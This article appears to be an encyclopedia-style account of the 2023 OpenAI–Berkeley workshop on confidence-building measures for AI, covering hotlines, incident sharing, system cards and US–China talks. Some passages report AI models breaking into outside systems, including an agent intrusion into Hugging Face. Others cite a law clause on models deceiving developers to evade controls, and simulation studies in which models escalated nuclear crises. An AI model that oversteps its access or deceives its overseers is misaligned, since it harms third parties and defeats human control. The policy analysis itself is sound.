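# Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: the 2023 OpenAI–Berkeley workshop proceedings

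## The workshop and its case for confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that rivals take to make their conduct more predictable and so reduce hostility and the risk of an escalation neither side wants. Familiar examples from the Cold War include direct telephone lines between capitals, advance notice of military exercises, and invitations to foreign officers to observe them. In August 2023, OpenAI published *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which applied the idea to AI. The paper reported the proceedings of a workshop on how governments and AI companies could keep foundation models from causing or worsening international crises, and it proposed six measures.

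A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT ran on adapted versions of two of them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Shoker and colleagues also use the term for language models in general and for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. The same model can summarise intelligence reports, write software or fake a politician's voice, so a government that knows its rival has one still knows very little about how the rival plans to use it.

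### Notice, inspection and the European precedent

The term CBM seems to have entered diplomacy in a United Nations resolution of 1955, after the United States proposed "Open Skies", or mutual aerial observation. CBMs became a working part of arms control in the 1970s, when the two Cold War alliances and Europe's neutral states were looking for ways to avoid war by accident or miscalculation. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 and the Stockholm Document of 1986 contained such measures, and the Vienna Document of 1990 compiled and developed them. Under the Vienna Document, states exchange information about their forces every December, give notice of certain military activities and admit foreign inspectors. Between 1992 and 2012 they averaged about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year.

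A general who sees tanks gathering near the border has to guess whether they are there to train or to attack. Confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of an exercise and an observer on site, reduce that uncertainty.

A treaty binds its parties in law, while most CBMs are political promises or informal habits. A treaty can still contain CBMs, and Shoker and colleagues count the exchanges of troop data under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe among their historical examples. Arms control in the stricter sense limits or bans weapons, whereas a CBM such as giving notice of a military exercise does not. That difference is important for AI because a ban on all military uses of such a widespread civilian technology is probably infeasible, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think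 tank. Domestic AI regulation governs what companies owe to consumers, while a CBM concerns what one state can safely conclude about another. The same document may serve both purposes, and Shoker and colleagues point out that developers were already building some of the measures they discuss as consumer protections.

### Who took part, and what they added

OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, hosted the workshop. People from AI labs, government, academia and civil society heard presentations and then worked in small groups to design possible measures. Of the 23 authors, five worked at OpenAI and seven at Berkeley or its lab. The others came from Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models), the Center for a New American Security, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Centre for the Governance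 of AI and the Institute for Security and Technology. Some participants chose to stay anonymous. The paper does not represent the views of its authors' employers.

None of the named authors lists a government employer or a Chinese institution. That isn't a fault in a first workshop, but CBMs are agreements between rivals, and these authors could only guess at what the other side would accept.

Before the workshop, Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney had argued in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the Cold War's arrangements for sharing information could help manage the risks of military AI. Horowitz and Paul Scharre followed with CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which covers dangers such as combat too fast for human control and autonomous vehicles whose programming leads them into a confrontation no commander wanted. Horowitz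 and Kahn published another article on the subject in 2021. At the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas launched a project in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) to map the risks first and then consult on measures.

Most earlier work on confidence-building measures for AI concerned military systems. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary with the same title as the proceedings, Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023) write that they hoped to draw attention to the risks of broad adoption, both civilian and military, and to add measures suited to foundation models. The proceedings also give companies a role. Private firms build most foundation models, so a lab can carry out several of the measures itself without waiting for a government to act.

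### The measures

The abstract of the proceedings lists six measures, but the body lists seven because it separates red teaming from table-top exercises. Shoker and colleagues sort them into four categories borrowed from the UN's disarmament office, though they warn that many measures fit more than one.

| Measure | What the parties would do | Main category |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Agree in advance on a link between governments for use in a crisis | Communication and coordination |
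| Incident sharing | Report failures, misuse and near misses to other companies or governments | Communication and coordination |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Publish a system's intended uses, limits and test results | Transparency |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Attach a record of origin and edits to media, or put a detectable pattern in AI output | Observation and verification, also transparency |
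| Collaborative red teaming | Jointly try to make a model fail or reveal dangerous abilities | Cooperation and integration |
| Table-top exercises | Play through an imagined crisis and decide how to respond | Cooperation and integration |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Exchange safety data and tests, for example on what a model should refuse | Cooperation and integration |

The measures on the list offer little verification. The Vienna Document relied on inspectors who could count troops and equipment on site. Shoker and colleagues concede that software spreads easily and evades monitoring, and none of their measures gives an inspector anything comparable to count. Provenance records can help trace an image, but a rival cannot use them to find out what a defence ministry is running on its own servers.

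### The argument, and how well it holds

The case for these measures rests on four claims. Misperception has helped cause wars and escalations that neither side wanted, and foundation models add new ways to misperceive. Predictable conduct makes misperception less likely. Finally, a few parties can agree on voluntary measures sooner than many can agree on a treaty, and those measures may later become rules.

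Shoker and colleagues give misperception "a prominent causal role" in both world wars, in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and in the more recent wars in Iraq and Syria. This claim is broader than their argument needs and hard to defend, since a leader can misjudge an enemy badly and still want the war. Their better examples are the false alarms that nearly led to a nuclear exchange and the militaries that shot down civilian airliners by mistake. In those cases somebody acted, or almost acted, on a mistaken belief, and better information might have stopped them.

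CBMs can do much less against a government that has decided to attack. On 11 February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of Russian military activity around its borders. Russia let the 48-hour deadline pass, did not attend the emergency meeting on 15 February, and invaded later that month. Russia's failure to cooperate still gave other states some warning, although the procedure did not prevent the invasion. When Russia refused a Latvian inspection that January, Latvia's defence minister said the refusal raised suspicions that Russia had something to hide.

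Shoker and colleagues claim that foundation models add new sources of misperception through several mechanisms. An accident happens when a system malfunctions. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders or operators use a system inappropriately and unintentionally worsen a crisis. Unintentional conflict can follow when uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave makes it hard for states to signal clearly to each other. Examples include a model that inserts a plausible falsehood into a summary of surveillance data, and a faked video like the one of March 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. An AI system within a military team can also leave outsiders unsure whether a person or a machine made a fatal decision.

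By 2023, no one had observed much of this. Shoker and colleagues rely on examples from "adjacent technologies", such as the Aegis air-defence system aboard the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. They call the risks of foundation models themselves "currently nascent or empirically unconfirmed". The direction of the effect is not obvious either. In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre allowed that AI could make rival forces harder to judge, since more of a military's strength would lie in software, but also that AI used for intelligence could make them easier to judge and so prevent some conflicts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* emphasises psychology and organisational behaviour more than the technology itself. If that is right, whether a model is dangerous could depend on which military command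 uses it.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Two studies from 2026 provide evidence the workshop did not have, at least on how language models respond to a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

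On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also gave nuclear-level actions a 5–15% chance of accidentally coming out one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen, and only the player who suffered the accident learned that it was one.

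At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic strike. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less escalatory option that the accident rule raised to full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

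Context changed behaviour a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, and won six of eight with one. With the deadline, its median peak on the ladder rose from 175, a little above nuclear signalling, to 900, beyond the threat of a strategic strike.

The rules of the game account for some of these alarming numbers. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead ended the game in a knockout. Both sides also lost forces as the fighting grew heavier, but the scoring still gave players some reason never to concede. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. There were also no humans in the game. Inadvertent escalation in the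 workshop's sense involves a leader or operator who misuses a system, and a contest between two models cannot show how often that would happen.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a different method and got much less alarming results. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country making the decision, and ran every version five times on each of eight models, collecting about 380,000 answers. Each question stood alone, with fixed options and no opponent. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the escalation scenarios. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

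The gap between 95% and 2% arises partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both players. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, a little under half of such games would include it at least once. The opponents, deadlines and scoring presumably explain much of the rest.

The inconsistency of the answers may be the more useful finding for the workshop's argument. When a model was asked an identical escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences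 in doctrine. They had no human answers for comparison, and a multiple-choice test is very different from a working military system. Still, a government that consults such a model may get different advice when it repeats a question, which would make its behaviour harder for a rival to forecast. This supports the claim that foundation models can add uncertainty, but does not show that they have yet worsened a real crisis.

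### Does predictability serve everyone?

Shoker and colleagues write that predictable behaviour between states "is in the interest of all parties". They later observe that states often prefer tools whose use is hard to trace, and exploit doubt about what counts as escalation so they can fight below the threshold of war. The two statements cannot both be true without qualification. They also admit that accurate information can be destabilising, for example if better sensors exposed the submarines that a country relies on to strike back.

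In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents treated its signals as credible and escalated for that reason. Language models in a zero-sum game are weak evidence about governments, but the worry that credible restraint invites escalation is an old one, and a defence ministry would surely raise it.

CBMs require a particular kind of predictability. A state can give notice of an exercise, so that its neighbour understands a troop movement, without revealing how it would respond to an attack. Horowitz and Scharre based their case on the narrower interest that all countries share in preventing a war nobody intended. Rivals should therefore find it easier to agree on reporting malfunctions than on labelling their propaganda, since a malfunction threatens both of them and unlabelled propaganda is useful to whoever made it.

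### Easy to adopt, easy to drop

The practical case for CBMs is that they require fewer parties to bargain, put less national credibility at stake, and can be revised as the technology changes. Broader agreements looked no more promising by 2025, when *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) described global talks on military AI as deadlocked. Europe's experience also shows that small measures can grow. But it took fifteen years to get from the Helsinki Final Act to the Vienna Document, and foundation models change much faster than the conventional forces those measures covered.

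CBMs are also less certain to make negotiations easier for AI than they were for tanks. Shoker and colleagues say that CBMs reduce the number of negotiating parties, but also that many of these measures will need companies and other outsiders to take part. A deal between two governments and half a dozen competing labs may be slow to reach. The participants also could not settle which incentives would bring different states in. One idea was to reward cooperative states with access to shared data, but this would mean little to the United States or China, since both have plenty.

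Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that states can discard CBMs more easily than treaties. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024), which shares four authors with the proceedings, adds that states can revoke a CBM in protest at a rival's behaviour and will join only if they read the risks in the same way. States can also avoid a CBM's requirements without withdrawing. Days before the invasion of Ukraine, Belarus answered questions about its joint exercise with Russia by saying that the exercise was too small to report. By late 2020, both Western and Russian forces were holding more snap exercises, which the Vienna Document's notice rules do not cover.

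Some measures survive bad relations. The 2024 article cites Russia, which kept notifying the United States of missile launches during the war in Ukraine, under an arrangement from the Cold War. Perhaps both sides kept the arrangement because a misread launch could kill everyone involved. How long AI measures last probably depends on whether two rivals fear any AI failure that much, which is still an open question.

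### Reception

In September 2023, Reddie and colleagues wrote that each of the six measures still lacked a path to implementation: a timetable, a division of labour between governments and companies, a governing arrangement, and named people with the authority to keep it running. In their 2024 article, they narrowed the programme and argued for exchanging the results of red teaming and model evaluations, reasoning that states will not sign up to a code of conduct without some shared scientific baseline.

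Most published discussion of the proceedings has come from the authors and their institutions, and there is little substantive criticism from outside. Interest in CBMs for AI has continued, but much of it arose independently of the proceedings. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence. A Multilateral Perspective* reports on a survey of national representatives and a workshop with them, which UNIDIR later held as part of a project begun the year before the proceedings appeared. *Trust by Design?*, a paper on military AI, calls CBMs "critical" and cites Puscas's 2022 paper and the 2021 article by Horowitz and Kahn for the point. Miles Brundage, one of the OpenAI authors, later wrote about the related problem of how a developer or a state can prove that its AI work is harmless. His paper, *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*,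 names CBMs as one inspiration, alongside verification in arms control.

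## Crisis hotlines and incident sharing

The first two measures on the workshop's list, hotlines and incident sharing, both share information, but for different purposes. A leader usually uses a hotline to find out whether the other side's latest action was intentional. People who run similar systems can learn from incident reports what went wrong, so the reports can be worth sending even if no crisis follows.

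AI can make the cause of an incident harder to identify, which gives hotlines an additional use. If a drone crosses a border and fires, an officer may have ordered the strike, an operator may have followed a bad recommendation, or the software may have failed. These all look the same to the country on the other side. Shoker and colleagues want hotlines to help establish who or what caused an escalation, and to let rivals state in advance which actions they would not tolerate.

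The usual model for an AI hotline is the line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed an AI version. Before 1963, the Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a telegraph messenger, and the ambassador later recalled praying that he wouldn't stop on the way. The new link was much faster, and Ruhl notes that leaders used it to try to calm things down during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A hotline delivers messages faster but doesn't ensure that the recipient believes them or cares, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan for nine years.

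### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed everyone on board.

Shoker and colleagues describe a chain of errors. The ship's Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a military aircraft. The captain, whom critics later called needlessly aggressive, had to decide under great pressure. The commander of a nearby American ship, the USS Sides, correctly concluded that the plane was civilian, but he assumed that Aegis was more reliable than his own judgment and did not share his view. Aegis eventually identified the plane correctly, but the operators stuck with its first identification.

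The US Defense Department's investigators put less of the blame on the ship's Aegis system. They found that it had collected accurate data showing the plane climbing, but that crew members under stress had reported the plane descending towards the ship. If the investigators were right, too much trust in Aegis explains why the crew of the Sides stayed silent better than it explains the Vincennes crew's decision to fire. The Vincennes crew might have held fire if they had read their own screens correctly.

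A hotline between Washington and Tehran would almost certainly not have saved the plane. The United States and Iran had broken off diplomatic relations in 1980. Even with a hotline, the captain would have had to doubt the identification enough to ask about it. His question would then have had to go through Washington and Tehran to the airport, and the answer would have had to return the same way, all within seven minutes. He would also have had to trust the Iranian government's answer while he was firing on its boats.

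Shorter communication links had a better chance of helping. The Vincennes sent radio warnings to the aircraft and got no reply, but a direct line to the civilian air traffic controllers at Bandar Abbas might have established what the aircraft was. A message from the Sides might have done the same, and the two American ships already had a way to communicate. Shoker and colleagues draw the broad lesson that "communication pathways" are needed, and do not claim that a hotline would have prevented the shooting.

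A hotline could have been more useful afterwards, when Iran was accusing the United States of shooting on purpose, but the Americans did not yet know what had happened. Hours after the shooting, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the plane had been descending and had left its air corridor. Both claims were wrong, and a hotline message that day would probably have repeated them. A government that wants to explain an AI accident to a rival will need reliable logs of what the system displayed and who acted on it, and documents such as system cards that describe how the system normally behaves.

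### The call that China's military refused

In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. American officials called it a spy balloon, while China said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. After an American fighter shot it down, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, but China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), refused the call. China's defence ministry said the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

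Shoker and colleagues collect other explanations from researchers at the time. One was that the PLA sees CBMs and transparency as "disadvantageous", and as a way of normalising "increasingly brazen behavior", presumably by American forces near China. Another was that American military culture prizes avoiding escalation, while a Chinese officer's first concern is to avoid being blamed for a mistake or having to carry the message to the leadership.

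These explanations call for different remedies. If officers fear blame, the two sides could name in advance who answers the phone, give that person standing permission to pick up, and rehearse the call in exercises. Rehearsal would not help if Chinese leaders believe that a reliable hotline encourages the United States to take more risks with its ships and aircraft. They would then see an unanswered phone as useful because it makes the Americans more careful.

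From this episode, Shoker and colleagues conclude that hotlines may work only if the parties share values about the risks of foundation models and both believe that CBMs make unnecessary escalation less likely. They add that a third military power could have reasons to exploit a conversation between the other two. The first condition is probably too strict. Washington and Moscow shared very few values in 1963, and a common fear of nuclear war kept their hotline going. The second condition fits the balloon case better, since the PLA may not have believed that answering would make China safer.

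Relations between the U.S. and Chinese militaries later improved. Charter 97's *U.S. And China To Open Military-to-military Communication Channels* (2025), citing CNN, reports that in November 2025 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries had agreed to set up new channels "to de-conflict and de-escalate" problems. An agreement made in a calm period is weak evidence that either side will answer during a crisis.

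### What the workshop left open on incidents

Aviation, healthcare, cybersecurity and the electric vehicle industry already share reports of accidents and near misses. The military example in the proceedings is the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer that collided with a merchant ship off Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew misunderstood the settings on their new touchscreen controls, which contributed to the accident. This information would have been useful to any navy about to install similar screens.

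Public databases of AI incidents existed by 2023, but Shoker and colleagues observed that they consisted mostly of journalists' investigations. One entry concerned a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon. Participants suggested a similar database for international security incidents caused by foundation models, perhaps with a focus on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour. Journalists seldom hear about near misses inside laboratories or defence ministries, so this database would depend on reports from people who have reasons not to disclose them.

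The participants could not agree on what would count as an incident. Shoker and colleagues offer a possible distinction between dangerous new capabilities, such as a model that can design a biochemical agent, and large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. Reporting a capability is more sensitive than reporting how somebody misused a product, because it reveals to competitors and foreign governments how good the product is.

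The proceedings also leave open why a company would report an incident. A company that files a report faces embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, while its competitors get most of the benefit. The proceedings point to methods from other industries for protecting trade secrets and users' privacy, including anonymised data, encryption, trusted third parties and non-disclosure agreements. Anonymity would be hard to preserve, though, because so few companies train the most capable models that a rival can often guess which one had the accident.

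The simplest incident-sharing scheme is an informal meeting between labs that already know each other. For a larger scheme, participants proposed a body modelled on a computer emergency response team (CERT), which collects reports of attacks and software flaws, helps victims respond and warns others who might be exposed. This approach suits AI incidents that can be fixed, such as a trick that gets past several companies' safeguards. It works less well for dangerous capabilities, because nobody can patch a model's ability to help with a weapon, and malicious readers might learn what to try from a widely circulated warning.

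### Company agreements and a reporting law

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, came close to the informal version in March 2025, when it announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", which is broad enough to include both kinds of incident in the proceedings. The companies have a reason to take part because they may learn of a problem before it affects them. But all six were American, so the agreement could do little directly to reassure the Chinese government.

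California uses the force of law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As enacted, the law counts these events as incidents:

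- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only SB 53's deception clause covers anything like a near miss. Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Aviation safety depends heavily on reports of events in which nobody was hurt, and SB 53 requires very few such reports.

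The law is clearer than the workshop was on the other questions. The largest developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to report. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries. Because the law is domestic regulation, it is not strictly a CBM. A foreign government would learn only what California or the federal government chose to disclose.

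In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026). Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, the two countries whose misreading of an AI incident would probably be the most dangerous.

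### The cyber incidents of 2026

Shoker and colleagues left cyber risks out of their paper. They explained in a footnote that the subject deserved its own forum, because lawyers had already produced the Tallinn Manuals on how international law applies to cyber operations, NATO had made announcements about what counts as cyber war, and a United Nations expert group had worked on norms for states. This was a sensible way to keep the workshop manageable, but it excluded what turned out to be some of the clearest examples of the problem.

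In 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) also describes a coordinated intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Employees of OpenAI and Hugging Face had helped write the 2023 proceedings.

Khalid points out that the intrusion involved no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. If the outside system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen an attack coming from an American company's machines, with no quick way to tell whether it was an accident or an operation ordered by Washington. They could get an explanation over a hotline, and earlier incident reports would make it easier to believe because they would already know that models sometimes do this. However, SB 53 would probably not require a developer to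 report a break-in that injured nobody and did limited damage, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

### The US–China channel

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then held no more for two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the gap remarkable given the number of incidents with advanced systems. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

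Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both countries had agreed to use it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published almost the same sentences in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), but with "AI" in place of "SI".

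The two texts agree except on the name, and they give equally little detail. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The workshop had struggled with the same questions in 2023. The resemblance does not show that the workshop influenced the agreement, because neither government credits the proceedings in its announcement of the channel, and Ruhl and others had been proposing similar arrangements for years.

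The channel would combine the two measures. In a New York speech on 10 November, covered in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent described it as a way to give rapid warnings of serious incidents. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. There is no public sign yet that the channel works.

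Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel make more sense as CBMs than as arms control, because they would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. She writes that both governments worry about miscalculation and about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons, but that China also judges AI by the danger it poses to the Communist Party's rule. This could complicate any definition of an incident. For example, Beijing might see a chatbot that spreads forbidden political material as a security emergency, while Washington might see it as ordinary speech.

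The lack of verification matters most when a government also uses a warning to deny intent. If an American model breaks into a Chinese network, the US government can use the channel to say that nobody ordered it, but it could send the same message if it had ordered the attack. Chinese officials would need evidence to judge whether the denial was true, perhaps logs from the company or an offer to help shut the model down. Neither government has said that such evidence would accompany an alert.

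Stronger terms would have been harder to agree on. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* takes a similar position, welcoming crisis channels but opposing any enforceable limit on American companies. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argued that talks would also let Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Because that argument is public, it may make Chinese officials less forthcoming.

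Much may depend on what the two governments do between emergencies. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. The balloon episode supports them, at least if officers refused the call because they feared blame, since people who speak every month have less to fear from answering. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum with regular meetings and a narrow agenda. Their precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. But China called off those meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they were still suspended when the balloon crossed the United States. They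 resumed in April 2024.

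## System cards, published procedures and content provenance

Governments and companies mostly use hotlines and incident reports after something has gone wrong. They can also publish information beforehand about what an AI system does, how officials test and approve it, or where a particular video came from. The proceedings recommend all of these, but rivals still have to decide whether to believe the information.

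### System cards

Developers publish system cards to describe a system's intended uses, limits and test results. The cards resemble documents that makers of aircraft and medicines write. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, months before the proceedings appeared. Shoker and colleagues thought system cards could be useful between states because a card can describe what a model does without giving outsiders the model or the research needed to copy it.

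"Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence" says that system cards for defence systems should cover the risks that come from their users, including the tendency to rely on a system too much. Its example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya as a case of a lethal autonomous weapon being used in combat, and specialists are still unsure how much it did without its operators. A card explaining how the drone selects targets and what its operator normally does would have narrowed the disagreement, but probably wouldn't have settled it, because a card cannot show which mode the operators chose that day.

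Shoker and colleagues also wanted policymakers to find and understand the cards easily. In 2023 many cards were on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and were written for machine-learning engineers. Length is now a problem too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, has more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The card covers one model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

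Such cards mainly report tests the company ran before release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic judged that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new worrying signs of pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A foreign ministry could learn from this which dangers Anthropic looks for, but much less about how an army uses the model, since an army may change the safeguards, connect the model to its own databases and give it to operators working under fire. No card for a military deployment appears to be public.

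### The problem of checking

The main objection in the proceedings is that outsiders often cannot check a system card's claims. Many developers do not release their base models, the versions that exist before further training makes them safer and easier to use. Cards often describe the base model, so someone testing the public version can't reproduce the results. A government might also overstate its model's capabilities to deter an attack, or understate them to avoid provoking a rival.

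Even honest system cards can contain mistakes. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had "Mythos" where they should have had "Fable". The errors were small, but a reader without the test results would have had trouble finding them. To address this kind of problem, Shoker and colleagues wanted joint red teaming to back up the cards. California's SB 53 also helps a little with commercial models, because it forbids developers of the largest ones from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not bind foreign defence ministries.

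*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering but dropped much of their meaning. Engineers assess a nuclear plant against a level of risk that society has accepted. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of the field, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI, so test results alone cannot show that a military system is safe enough to use.

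This is a strong argument against deploying a system on the basis of its card, but a weaker one against using cards as CBMs. A navy trying to interpret the odd behaviour of a rival's drone would benefit from knowing how often the drone misidentifies ships, even if the two countries disagree about what error rate is acceptable.

Arms control agreements have sometimes used inspections to give states reason to believe each other's claims. Shoker and colleagues cite the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty on aerial observation. The biological convention is a poor example because it has no inspectorate. Its members exchange annual declarations as confidence-building measures, and in most years fewer than half have submitted one. AI measures without inspection could easily have similarly low participation.

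Because software is easy to copy and hide, efforts to detect or prevent misuse of AI have focused on hardware. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking materials, mainly to Russia and China. Shoker and colleagues point out that such controls are not necessarily CBMs and doubt that hardware controls alone could prevent misuse. Better algorithms reduce the computing power a developer needs, and users can adapt an open model or pay for access to someone else's. Export controls also don't restrict how a state uses the technology it already has.

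### Publishing how a system gets approved

A state that won't describe its systems may still be willing to describe how it decides whether they are safe. Shoker and colleagues offer several options, which run roughly from the most revealing to the least:

- share basic tests and good practice for checking AI systems, or even develop the tests together with rivals;
- publish the rules for buying and approving systems, including minimum standards of performance;
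- name the officials who must approve worrying capabilities;
- define which capabilities need that extra approval.

The proceedings cite the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, as an example of a published procedure. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The 2023 version lists the posts of the senior officials who must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

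A Chinese officer can learn from the directive who makes the decision, but not whether a particular drone has passed the review or received a waiver. The officer also has to guess what "appropriate" means. Shoker and colleagues call the directive progress but concede that it does not satisfy all advocates. That assessment seems fair, because the directive publicly commits the Pentagon to a process, so an abrupt change in the text would be informative.

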